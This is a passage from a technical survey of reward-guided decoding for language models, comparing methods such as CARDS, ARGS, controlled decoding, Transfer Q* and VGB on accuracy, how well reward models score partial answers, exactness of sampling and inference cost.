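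On the second base model, Mistral-7B, CARDS raised the average reward from 5.05 to 12.49, compared with 8.85 for ARGS, but GPT-4 scored the two methods almost equally, at 7.65 and 7.57. When the LLaMA reward model graded the same Mistral-7B systems, CARDS got 6.14, the unsteered model 6.05 and ARGS 2.05. Nearly all of CARDS's gain was therefore specific to the reward model that had chosen its segments, which looks like over-optimization. CARDS did better in the reverse check. On LLaMA-7B, the Mistral reward model gave it 3.89, ARGS 2.94 and the unsteered model 1.58.

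Another test replaced the entropy rule with a simpler one that ends a segment at every full stop. The reward rose from 12.17 to 13.44 and the GPT-4 score from 7.66 to 7.80, but decoding took 55% more calls to the base model. This supports the idea that complete segments are easier to judge, though the entropy rule seems to matter more for speed than for quality.

Xu and colleagues provide some independent support. In their comparisons against DPO, CARDS won 37.9% and ARGS won only 24.4%, though CARDS still lost more often than it won. Both methods started from reward models trained on whole answers, so it probably helped that CARDS scores segments instead of tokens.

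### How well trained models judge partial answers

The most direct recent measurements come from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026). Nikulkov trained ordinary reward models from current open models on a public dataset of preference pairs, then tested how often they ranked the preferred answer higher when given either both whole answers or only the first half of each. He also trained two alternatives. One adds loss terms that pull each prefix's score towards both the final score and the next prefix's score, much as CD-FUDGE and CD-Q do. The other defines the reward through token probabilities, as DPO does, and is close in form to GenARM's reward model.

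| Starting model | Ordinary, whole answers | Ordinary, first halves | Added prefix terms, first halves | DPO-style, first halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 63.5% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 74.3% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 88.9% | 78.3% |

On first halves, the ordinary models were barely better than chance, and the best of them reached only 60%. The retrained models were right up to 89% of the time on the same halves, so the ordinary models' low accuracy did not come from a lack of information. The retrained models also kept their accuracy on whole answers. The DPO-style models judged halves well but were less accurate on whole answers, at 78% to 84%.

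The ordinary scores also jumped from token to token. For the model based on Qwen3-4B, the average squared change from one token to the next was 8.1, or a typical jump of 2.8 points. With w = 1.5, a difference of that size between two candidates would change their odds by a factor of about 70. The added terms cut this average to 0.26. In one example, an answer listed Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The retrained model's score fell sharply at the error, while the ordinary model's score fluctuated throughout.

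Earlier tests on partial answers also found low accuracy. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cut HH-RLHF answers short and found that ordinary reward models preferred the prefix of the better answer 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. These figures are harder to interpret, because five tokens may not contain enough information for any judge to do much better. Rashid and colleagues had two people compare 40 pairs of summaries, some cut short. The reward model agreed with the two people on 80% of the full-length pairs and on 43% to 50% of the shortened ones, but there were only ten pairs at each length.

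Xie and colleagues also found a complication for PARGS. Ordinary reward models agreed more than 65% of the time with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, used in place of human judges, about which prefix was better as written. Those judges agreed with the labels that prefixes inherit from whole answers less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. A reward model may therefore judge the text so far fairly well but predict poorly how the answer will turn out. Xie and colleagues worry that inherited labels teach a model to ignore the meaning of the text, so they discard prefixes on which a reference reward model disagrees with the label. With Llama-3.2-3B, their scorer raised the average reward of ARGS only from 2.51 to 2.60, and that of CARDS from 2.74 to 3.01.

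Ordinary reward models do much better in other measurements. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, Quamar and colleagues found that the correlation between partial and final rewards rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score of an answer's first 100 tokens and the score of the whole answer. Some of its answers were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical.

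Correlations like these can be high even when the scores are of little use for decoding. If some prompts receive low scores whatever the answer, partial and final scores will rise and fall together across prompts, but a decoder only compares continuations of the same prompt. The correlations also measure how well a partial score predicts the model's own final score, while Nikulkov tested whether it picks the answer labelled as better in the data.

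Where the text is cut may also explain part of the difference. Nikulkov cut every answer at its midpoint, usually mid-sentence, while CARDS scores text at segment boundaries. His results therefore do not refute Li and colleagues' claim, although their own accuracy tests used older models. Scoring the same current reward models at midpoints and at sentence ends would show whether the cutoff matters.

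*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) confirms that the information is present early in an answer. Reward models trained on only the first 40% or 50% of each answer did about as well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, as those trained on full answers. Like Nikulkov's results with retrained models, this suggests that the weakness comes from how people usually train reward models, and that retraining can fix much of it.

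The problem the theorem describes does occur in practice for ARGS. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that prefix scores are useful, and at an arbitrary token in current models they mostly aren't. Retrained models have produced good results, but on an easier task than the one ARGS faces. They were used to compare halves of two different answers, which may differ in hundreds of tokens, while ARGS compares texts that differ only in the last token.

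Segments give the reward model more text to compare, but a wrong rejection can still discard the start of a good answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that learned reward and value models generally cannot guarantee that discarding a prefix is safe. CARDS reduces this risk by sometimes accepting a segment that scores below the target, whereas a decoder that keeps only the highest-scoring block always discards the others.

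## Do token-level methods reach the distribution that RLHF aims at?

RLHF aims at the tilted distribution, which weights each whole answer's probability under the base model by the exponential of its scaled reward. A decoder that picks one token at a time can sample from exactly this distribution if it scores each candidate token by the log of the expected exponentiated reward over possible completions. Controlled decoding uses the expected reward instead, so it generally samples from a different distribution. Small errors in the estimated values can also add up over a long answer.

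### The exact rule for the next token

Consider the probability that an answer drawn from the tilted distribution begins with a certain prefix. It is a sum over all answers with that beginning:

$$\pi^{*}(y_{\le t} \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)\,U(x, y_{\le t})}{Z(x)}, \qquad U(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[e^{\,w\,r(x,y)}\big]$$

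Here U is the average of $e^{wr}$ over the base model's completions of the prefix. Dividing by the same expression for the prefix without its last token gives

$$\pi^{*}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\frac{U(x, y_{\le t})}{U(x, y_{<t})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so a decoder samples exactly from the tilted distribution if it multiplies each token's base probability by U and renormalizes.

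Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues prove this identity in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) and note that Yang and Klein observed it earlier. The FUDGE rule is a special case. If we replace $e^{wr}$ with 1 for answers that have the wanted attribute and 0 for the rest, U is the probability that the finished answer will have the attribute. With a perfect classifier, FUDGE samples exactly from the base model's distribution restricted to answers with the attribute.

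U is hard to compute, since its value for the bare prompt is Z(x). A scorer could learn it the way CD-FUDGE learns expected rewards, with $e^{wr}$ as the training target instead of $r$. But this fixes w at training time, and a few high-scoring answers would dominate the loss because their targets are so much larger. At w = 1, an answer with reward 4 has a target of 55 and one with reward 6 has a target of 403.

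### How controlled decoding differs

Controlled decoding multiplies each base probability by $e^{wV}$, where V is the expected reward. It exponentiates the average, while the exact rule averages the exponentials. Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the gap:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,w r}\big] \;\ge\; e^{\,w\,\mathbb{E}[r]}$$

The two sides are equal only if every completion has the same reward. Controlled decoding therefore gives too small a factor to any token whose completions vary in reward, and the shortfall is largest where the rewards vary most. After renormalization, these tokens lose probability to tokens whose completions have more uniform rewards.

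Dividing the logarithm of U by w gives the soft value, which allows the two rules to be compared on the scale of the reward. If the rewards of the completions follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the soft value is $V + w\sigma^2/2$. With w = 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.75 points above the expected reward. But only differences between candidates matter. If another token's completions had a standard deviation of 0.9, its soft value would be 0.61 points above its expected reward, and the 0.14-point difference between these two increases would change the odds between the tokens by about 24%.

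The gap is much larger in the counterexample that Rashid and colleagues raised against controlled decoding. In their example, token A leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance, token B always leads to a reward of 4, and each token has a base probability of 0.5.

| w | Share of A, controlled decoding | Share of A, exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 58% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 79% |
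| 2 | 0.03% | 96% |

At w = 1, controlled decoding compares $e^0 = 1$ with $e^4 \approx 55$. The exact rule compares the average of $e^6$ and $e^{-6}$, about 202, with the same 55. The two rules nearly agree at w = 0.1, but they move in opposite directions as w grows.

At w = 1, the exact rule produces the answer worth 6 in 79% of cases and the answer worth 4 in the rest. Its average reward is 5.57, at a divergence of 0.72 nats from the base model. Controlled decoding also avoids the ending worth −6 when it reaches that choice, but it rarely does, so its average reward is 4.04, at 0.62 nats. On the RLHF objective, reward minus KL divergence divided by w, the exact rule scores 4.85 and controlled decoding 3.42.

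The rules give different results because controlled decoding assumes that the base model finishes the answer alone, while the exact rule assumes that steering continues. If the base model finished alone, choosing A 79% of the time would give an average reward of 0.85, compared with 2 for the unsteered model.

The exact rule's advantage also depends on the reward model being accurate. At w = 1, an answer whose reward is 2 points too high gets 7.4 times its proper weight, and under the exact rule this error affects the weight of every token that could lead to the answer. Controlled decoding averages the error with the rewards of the other endings before weighting the token, so it may be less prone to over-optimization, although the example doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

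### Should values depend on the base model?

Rashid and colleagues conclude from the same example that values should not depend on the base model, so they score a prefix by the reward of its best possible ending. As w grows without limit, the soft value approaches the reward of the best ending that the base model could produce. Whether Rashid and colleagues are right depends on the goal. Someone who wants only an answer with the highest possible reward, however unlike the base model's usual text, does not need the base model's probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that greedy decoding with exact best-ending values always finds such an answer.

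At any finite w, however, the tilted distribution depends on the base model, so the values that produce it must too. Suppose that after token A the good ending has a base probability of one in a million, and keep w = 1. If each token is scored by its best ending, A gets 6 and B gets 4, and the decoder chooses A 88% of the time. At the next choice, the good ending's weight of $10^{-6} \times e^6$ is smaller than the bad ending's $e^{-6}$, so the decoder writes the bad ending 86% of the time. The average reward is −3.3, compared with −1 for the unsteered model. The exact rule would choose A about once in 19,000 times.

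| Value for A in the original example, w = 1 | A | B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward under the base model | 0 | 4 | 1.8% |
| Soft value | 5.31 | 4 | 79% |
| Best ending | 6 | 4 | 88% |

Expected rewards are also easier to learn, because a scorer can estimate them by regression on sampled endings. But a decoder can fail even with exact expected rewards if it always picks the token with the highest one. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with answers made of zeros and ones, all equally likely under the base model. For answers of 20 tokens, starting with 1 guarantees a reward of about 0.002. Starting with 0 gives a reward of 1 if the last ten tokens are all 0 (a chance of about 0.001) and 0 otherwise.

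Greedy decoding chooses 1 as the first token because its score is 0.002, against 0.001 for 0, and ends with a reward close to zero. A beam search that keeps 512 partial answers also fails, because throughout the first half of the answer every prefix that starts with 1 ranks above every prefix that starts with 0. A decoder that samples tokens in proportion to base probability times value starts with 0 a third of the time, and then always gets the reward of 1.

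### Transfer Q\*: values from an aligned model

If steering continues after the current token, it might be better to estimate values from completions that resemble steered text. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) takes those completions from an already aligned model, typically one trained with DPO. Many such models are freely available.

At each step, the method draws k = 10 candidate tokens from the aligned model. The aligned model then completes the answer after each candidate, and the reward model's score for the finished text becomes the candidate's value. The decoder multiplies the aligned model's probability for each candidate by the exponential of its weighted value and samples the next token in proportion to the result. The reward model therefore scores only finished answers, but the decoder needs a full completion for every candidate at every step.

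In the example with tokens A and B, suppose the aligned model samples exactly from the tilted distribution at w = 1. After A, it almost always writes the ending worth 6, so the estimated values of A and B are 6 and 4. The aligned model's weights already reflect the reward, and it prefers A to B by 79% to 21%. Guidance with a weight of 1 applies the reward again during decoding and raises A's share to 96%, its share under the tilted distribution at w = 2.

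Transfer Q\* therefore aims at a higher reward than the aligned model's, and its output generally diverges further from the original model. Chakraborty and colleagues bound this divergence, but their bound grows with the length of the answer. For an answer of 128 tokens, with rewards between 0 and 1 and both weights equal to 1, the bound is 129 nats, which hardly constrains the output.

If the available model was aligned to a different reward, the method multiplies each completion's score by the completion's probability under a model aligned to the target reward, divided by its probability under the available model. By the formula for the tilted distribution, this ratio is proportional to the exponential of the difference between the two rewards, scaled by the weight used in alignment. Omitting this correction gave poor results in synthetic tests where the rewards differed. But with only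 one completion per candidate, the correction can make the estimates very noisy.

Chakraborty and colleagues used models of about 7 billion parameters for the main experiments. GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts in each of three settings, and the table shows how often Transfer Q\* won or tied.

| Opponent | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS on the unaligned model | 86.7% | 72.0% | 75.3% |
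| ARGS on the DPO model | 68.0% | 71.3% | 74.0% |
| DPO model without guidance | 70.7% | 77.3% | 70.0% |
| Controlled decoding, approximate version | 66.7% | 65.3% | 67.3% |

Even against controlled decoding, Transfer Q\* won more often than it lost unless ties made up about 30% of the comparisons. Its average reward was up to 1.45 times as high, though the reward scale has no natural zero. The controlled-decoding baseline had no trained prefix scorer because the original code was unavailable. As Chakraborty and colleagues describe it, controlled decoding also takes its token probabilities and completions from the unaligned model. Transfer Q\* changes both, so the comparison cannot isolate how much the better values contributed. The results against the DPO model and against ARGS on that model are more informative because all three methods start from the same weights.

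### What exact values would save

The simplest exact way to sample from the tilted distribution is to accept or reject whole answers. The base model writes an answer, and the decoder either accepts it with probability proportional to $e^{wr}$ or starts again. This needs no prefix scorer, but it can take a very long time.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the computation required with two coverage coefficients. The sequence-level coefficient is the largest factor by which the tilted distribution raises the probability of any whole answer, and the token-level coefficient is the largest such factor for any single next token. Rejection sampling over whole answers takes a number of attempts that grows with the sequence-level coefficient. Rejection sampling over single tokens, with exact values, takes a number of draws that grows with the token-level coefficient times the length of the answer, up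 to logarithmic factors.

Suppose the base model picks a, b or c with equal probability at every position, and an answer is acceptable only if it contains no c. Restricting the model to acceptable answers makes each acceptable answer of 100 tokens $1.5^{100}$ times as likely, so sampling whole answers until one is acceptable takes about $4 \times 10^{17}$ attempts on average. At each position, the restriction makes a and b only 1.5 times as likely, so a decoder with the exact values needs about 150 token draws for the whole answer.

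This saving depends on having the values, and Rohatgi and colleagues stress that computing them exactly is usually intractable. A trained scorer can only approximate them.

### How errors grow with length

In the same three-letter example, a small scoring error moves the decoder away from the target distribution, which gives a and b equal probability at every position. Suppose the scorer is exact except that it overestimates the value of every prefix ending in a by 10%. The decoder then chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

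For a single token this hardly matters, but the error pushes in the same direction every time. We can measure the effect with the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of answers. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. A normal approximation gives these figures:

| Length | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, decoder | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
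|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

At 100 tokens, the surplus of a's is about half a standard deviation, so one could rarely tell from a single answer which distribution it came from. At 10,000 tokens, the surplus is almost five standard deviations and the distributions barely overlap, because the surplus grows in proportion to the length while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance between the distributions is at least proportional to the error times the square root of the length, until it nears its maximum.

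The reward is no lower in this example, because the decoder still never writes a c, but the acceptable answers appear in the wrong proportions. Someone who needs one good answer might not notice, but someone who wants varied answers or samples that match the target distribution would.

In a second example from the same paper, the error does reduce the reward. Each token is 0 or 1, the base model chooses each with equal probability, and the reward is the fraction of ones. With w equal to the length of the answer, the tilted distribution chooses 1 at each position 73% of the time. Suppose the scorer gives each prefix the exact value of the prefix one token shorter. Both candidates for the next token then receive the same value, so guidance has no effect and the average reward is 0.50 instead of 0.73, even though every value is within a factor of 1.9 of the correct one.

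Real scorers may well lag in this way. Li and colleagues designed CARDS around the idea that a complete segment is easier to judge than an incomplete one, so a mistake may not affect the score until a few tokens after the decoder makes it. Scoring in blocks should help, because a scorer that lags by one token still covers 31 of the 32 tokens in a block. It also reduces the number of decisions at which errors can build up, from 128 to four for a 128-token answer. This may partly explain why blocks did better than single tokens in controlled decoding, as long as the scorer is no less accurate on blocks.

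### Values that do not compound errors

Errors do not have to grow with length. A value function is consistent if it satisfies the Bellman identity, which means that the value of every prefix equals the average value after the next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The exact U is consistent, and any other consistent function is the exact U for some other reward.

With consistent values $\hat U$, multiplying the decoder's probabilities over a whole answer cancels every intermediate value:

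$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\frac{\hat U(x, y_{\le t})}{\hat U(x, y_{<t})} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\hat U(x, y)}{\hat U(x)}$$

Only the values of the finished answer and the bare prompt remain. If each is within 10% of its true value, the probability of any answer is within a factor of 1.21 of its target, regardless of the answer's length.

The faulty scorer in the three-letter example is inconsistent. If we set the exact value of an acceptable prefix one token longer to 1, the scorer's average over the next tokens is (1.1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.70. But the scorer gives the current prefix 0.73 if it ends in a and 0.67 if it ends in b, and these mismatches do not cancel.

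Training a scorer by regression does not ensure that it is consistent. We can build in consistency by scoring each prefix with a second language model's probability for it divided by the base model's. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why values defined through a model's probabilities, though they may be harder to learn, have seemed to guide single tokens better than values from a separate scorer. The token probabilities of GenARM's reward model sum to 1, but this does not guarantee consistency, which requires a particular average under the base model.

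Controlled decoding is not consistent in this sense, even with perfect expected rewards. The expected rewards satisfy the Bellman identity, but by Jensen's inequality their exponentials generally do not. The gap between controlled decoding and the exact rule can therefore also compound.

### VGB: a sampler that can delete tokens

A decoder that only adds tokens cannot use later information to revise earlier choices. To address this, Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), which can also delete the last token. VGB adapts a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems.

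1. Each possible next token gets a weight, its base probability times the value of the extended prefix.
2. Deleting the last token also gets a weight, the value of the current prefix.
3. VGB chooses one of these moves at random in proportion to the weights, and repeats the procedure from the new prefix.

The main results are proved for a version of the walk that also stays where it is half the time, to guarantee that it settles into a stable distribution.

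With exact values, the weights of all the next tokens add up to the value of the current prefix, so VGB deletes a token half the time. It deletes more often if the possible continuations are worse than the current value implied. In the example with the lagging scorer, the value of a prefix ignores its last token, but the values of the continuations include it. VGB therefore deletes a 0 with a probability of 65% and a 1 with a probability of 41%, so the late information still favours 1s.

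The walk can reach the tilted distribution even if the intermediate values are wrong. The prefixes form a tree in which each link joins a prefix to the same prefix with one more token. Each link's weight is the base model's probability of the longer prefix times that prefix's estimated value. At every prefix, VGB chooses among the links in proportion to their weights. In the long run, the walk visits each point in the tree in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished answer has only one link, with weight $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,w r(x,y)}$ if the decoder uses the true reward there. Finished answers therefore appear in the proportions of the tilted distribution. Errors in the intermediate values change how much time the walk spends on unfinished text, but not these proportions.

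The theorem also bounds the running time. If all intermediate values are within a constant factor of the truth and the final rewards are exact, the walk comes close to its long-run distribution in a number of steps that grows with the square of the length H, ignoring logarithmic factors. The walk may stop at an unfinished answer, so the decoder may have to rerun it up to about H times, and the total number of steps then grows with $H^3$. A known modification reduces this to $H^2$, and Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that methods of this kind cannot do much better. Ordinary token-level sampling takes H steps, which is 100 for a 100-token answer, while $H^2$ is 10,000.

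The guarantee is much weaker if the values are accurate only on average and the final rewards are inexact. In that case, VGB's probability of producing a typical answer from the tilted distribution may be too low by a factor of up to $48H(1+\varepsilon)^2/\delta$, where H is the number of tokens, ε measures the average error and δ is the share of answers that the guarantee leaves out. For 100 tokens, an error of 10% and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 58,000.

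Even this guarantee assumes small average errors on text from the tilted distribution. CD-FUDGE reduces the average error on text from the base model, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a low error there can be worthless. The base model may almost never write the prefixes that lead to the best answers, so a scorer can be uninformative on those prefixes and still have a tiny average error. No decoder that relies only on such a scorer is guaranteed to find those answers.

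### How VGB performed

Rohatgi and colleagues used short texts and rewards of 0 or 1 in their experiments. In practice, they stopped the walk at the first finished answer, which saves time but can bias the output.

For the bracket test, they trained a small language model on balanced sequences of 32 brackets, 80% of them square. They had it complete an opening of 16 round brackets, which it did correctly only 2.8% of the time. They trained the scorer on 10,000 of the model's completions of that opening. Each method then produced 3,000 completions without access to the true reward.

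| Method | Steps per answer | Correct | Distinct correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-level sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8, blocks of 1 token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32, blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| Best of 32, blocks of 16 tokens | 544 | 58.4% | 130 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Selecting the best of eight single tokens was slightly more accurate than VGB but kept producing the same few answers. VGB had high accuracy and the most varied output of any method in this table, but it took 23 times as many steps as token-level sampling. Momentum, which makes the walk keep adding or keep deleting tokens for longer, removed most of the extra steps.

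The best block methods used short blocks here, unlike in the controlled-decoding experiments. The scorer was trained on completions of this one opening, so it may have been accurate enough to judge single tokens. That training also took many samples for what it achieved, since 10,000 completions with a success rate of 2.8% would already include about 280 correct ones.

Another test used 12 openings and let the decoders check the final answer, so every output was correct. It compared where the opening brackets fell with where they fall in correct answers from the base model. VGB had a smaller error than token-level sampling for all 12 openings, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. The version with momentum was no better than token-level sampling, so it seems to gain speed but lose the distributional benefit.

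VGB averaged 416 steps per answer in this test. Rejecting whole answers averaged 604 steps, but it samples the right distribution exactly and needs no scorer. The reduction is modest for answers this short. In theory it should grow with length, but these bracket tests did not include longer answers.

In the Python test, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, wrote test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. All outputs were again valid, and the methods were compared on their output distributions. VGB came closer to the right distribution of list lengths than token-level sampling did, with an error of 70 against 92. If the runs were independent, that difference is about 2.2 standard errors. The two methods were about equal on item types and on the variety of the test cases.

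VGB's advantage also depended on the scorer's input. On the Python task, VGB produced valid test cases more often than token-level sampling when the scorer used the average of the language model's internal states over the answer so far, but not when it used only the state at the last token. Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that the last token's state mostly reflects recent tokens.

A final experiment needed no trained scorer. The same Qwen model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", which it managed in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual method forbids any token that contains the letter, so it checks only whether each prefix has already broken the rule. It produced one story about "hamburgars", because once the model had written most of "hamburger", it could not finish the word without an "e". VGB can instead go back and delete the word. Across a broad range of settings for how readily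 VGB backtracks, GPT-4o-mini rated its sentences more coherent than the usual method's, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probability.

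## What does guidance cost at inference time?

The overhead of token-level guidance depends mostly on the reward model's size relative to the base model and how often the decoder runs it. Published overhead figures range from 3% to more than 400%.

### Passes per token

For each new token, ARGS runs the base model once and the reward model once per candidate. Khanov and colleagues write the time for one step, with t tokens of text so far, as

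$$T(t) = T_{\mathrm{LM}}(t) + k \cdot T_r(t+1)$$

In the LLaMA-7B experiment in ARGS, the reward model was as large as the base model and scored 10 candidate tokens at each step (k = 10). Each generated token therefore took as much computation as 11 forward passes, one by the base model and 10 by the reward model, instead of the single pass needed without guidance.

How long a pass takes depends on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the others. Processing t tokens from scratch takes on the order of t² comparisons. Most of that work is the same from one step to the next, so a model can cache its internal results for the earlier tokens and process only the new one, which takes on the order of t comparisons. For a 100-token prompt, a 128-token answer and k = 10, the reward model processes 210,560 tokens over the whole answer without a cache and 1,380 with one.

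Caching doesn't remove the factor of k, the number of candidates at each step. When k is ten, the candidates end in ten different tokens, so each needs its own pass, and the decoder discards nine of the results. For a text of m tokens in total, ordinary decoding takes on the order of m² comparisons, and ARGS with a cache on the order of k·m².

With OPT-2.7b and k = 10, Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding and achieved 6.8% more reward. The slowdown is far below a factor of 11 because their OPT reward models had only 125 or 350 million parameters. Going by parameter counts, ten reward-model passes per token would raise total computation to 1.5 times the base model's with the smaller reward model and 2.3 times with the larger. They suggest reducing the slowdown further by scoring the candidates in parallel or using a smaller reward model. In their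 tests, the 125-million-parameter model guided decoding about as well as the larger one.

### Counting operations

Rashid and colleagues estimate the cost of PARGS in floating-point operations. A pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, leaving out the embeddings, and a transformer has about 12 × layers × width² such parameters. That gives 302 million for their scorer, DeBERTa-v3-large, 708 million for GPT-2 large and 6.4 billion for Llama-2-7B. With k = 10, the extra computation relative to the base model is

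$$\frac{10 \times 302}{708} \approx 4.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10 \times 302}{6{,}442} \approx 0.47$$

Best-of-10 writes nine additional answers, so they put its extra computation at 9 times the base model's, whatever the model.

This leaves out the scoring in best-of-10. The reward model reads ten finished answers, or ten tokens per position, as many as in guided decoding with k = 10. Including that work raises the extra compute for best-of-10 to 13.3 times that of ordinary decoding with GPT-2 large and 9.5 times with Llama-2-7B. Guidance therefore saves nine base-model passes per token, which is a large saving when the scorer is small.

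A more serious problem is that the estimate counts only one new token per candidate, which assumes a cache. DeBERTa processes text in both directions, so appending a token changes its internal results for all the earlier ones, and an ordinary cache can't be used. After 200 tokens of text, scoring ten candidates means processing 2,010 tokens instead of 10, and the extra computation for Llama-2-7B would be about 94 times the base model's. The figure of 0.47 applies to a left-to-right scorer of the same size. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it scores each answer only once.

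Missing or unused caches may also be part of the reason why Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues timed ARGS so differently.

Rashid and colleagues report the rewards achieved with this computation, and the table gives the gains over plain top-k sampling. The estimate for UltraFeedback applies their method to a 1.3-billion-parameter scorer that reads left to right.

| Task | Extra computation, PARGS | Reward gain, PARGS | Reward gain, best-of-10 |
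|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, GPT-2 large | 4.3× with a cache | 2.47 | 2.31 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 0.47× with a cache | 0.54 | 1.59 |
| UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B | about 1.9× | 0.39 | 1.33 |

On summarization, guidance improved results as much as best-of-10 did. On the other two tasks it improved them only about a third as much, so it was not a substitute for sampling ten answers there, even though it used less compute per token.

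### Computation, waiting time and memory

Operation counts don't measure how long a user waits for an answer. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) scores a decoding strategy by its accuracy minus separate penalties for the tokens it generates and the time the user waits. The distinction matters for ARGS because counting only output tokens leaves out everything the reward model reads, which would make ARGS look as efficient as greedy decoding.

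When a graphics processor generates a single answer, it spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. It can often process ten texts together in little more time than one. Suppose that a base-model pass takes 20 milliseconds and a reward-model pass 10, that a batch takes no longer than a single text, and that every answer has 512 tokens:

| Method | Tokens through base model | Tokens through reward model | First text appears | Answer complete |
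|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 512 | 0 | 0.02 s | 10.2 s |
| Token-level, k = 10 | 512 | 5,120 | 0.03 s | 15.4 s |
| Blocks of 32, N = 6 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 0.65 s | 10.4 s |
| Best-of-10 | 5,120 | 5,120 | 10.3 s | 10.3 s |

Token-level guidance does the least base-model work of the three guided methods but takes the longest to finish. Each token needs two passes in sequence, because the reward model can't start until the base model has proposed candidates, and the base model can't continue until the decoder has chosen one. However, the user can start reading almost at once, whereas best-of-10 shows nothing until the longest of its ten answers is complete. Blockwise decoding falls in between, since the user waits M tokens for each new block. In Mudgal and colleagues' length experiment, sampling six blocks at a time matched best-of-50. A decoder that backtracks, such as VGB, can't safely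 show text while generating it, because it may later delete what the user has read.

The table applies to an otherwise idle processor. On a busy server, ten parallel answers use capacity that could have served other users' requests, so total computation is a better measure of the resources each method uses.

Memory is also a limit. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a reward model of the same size doubles that. Each model's cache takes about half a megabyte per token, so ten separate copies of the cache for a 500-token text take about 2.6 gigabytes, whether they are for ten candidates in the reward model or ten answers in the base model. Deng and Raffel list these copies as a limitation of reward-augmented decoding because the memory grows in proportion to k, the number of candidates, and copying the caches slows generation. Candidates for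 the same position differ only in their last token, so a decoder can avoid most of the copies by storing the shared prefix once.

### Scorers built for cheap guidance

Deng and Raffel designed their reward model to reuse cached results. It is a GPT-2 small that processes text strictly left to right, so its results for earlier tokens stay valid when a new one is added. Over an answer of m tokens, it processes on the order of k·m tokens instead of k·m².

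To make the model useful on unfinished text, they trained it to predict the final label from every prefix, with more weight on later ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

Here $r_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens, $\hat r$ is the label of the whole text, between 0 and 1, and $l$ is the text's length. For a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. CD-FUDGE is based on the same idea, but it doesn't use these weights, and its texts are samples from the base model instead of labelled comments and reviews.

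They compared the cost with that of earlier methods, taking ordinary decoding as 1:

| Method | GPT-2 large | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 4.0× | 4.00× |
| GeDi | 1.9× | 1.01× |
| DExperts | 3.0× | 1.02× |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 3.4× | 1.03× |

The figures for reward-augmented decoding are for 20 candidates per token. With a base model almost a hundred times larger, the same 20 reward-model passes make up very little of the total compute. PPLM's relative overhead doesn't shrink in this way because PPLM works through the base model itself, so the compute it needs grows with the base model.

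A left-to-right reward model scores each word without access to what follows, which could make it less accurate. Deng and Raffel did not compare it with a bidirectional scorer, so the loss is unknown, but it did no visible harm on their tasks. Their method had the lowest average maximum toxicity of all the methods they compared, including those that retrain the base model. However, a very small model can recognize abusive language but is much less likely to identify whether a 65-billion-parameter model has answered a chemistry question correctly. Rewards that depend on such knowledge may need a larger reward model, which would raise the overhead above 3%.

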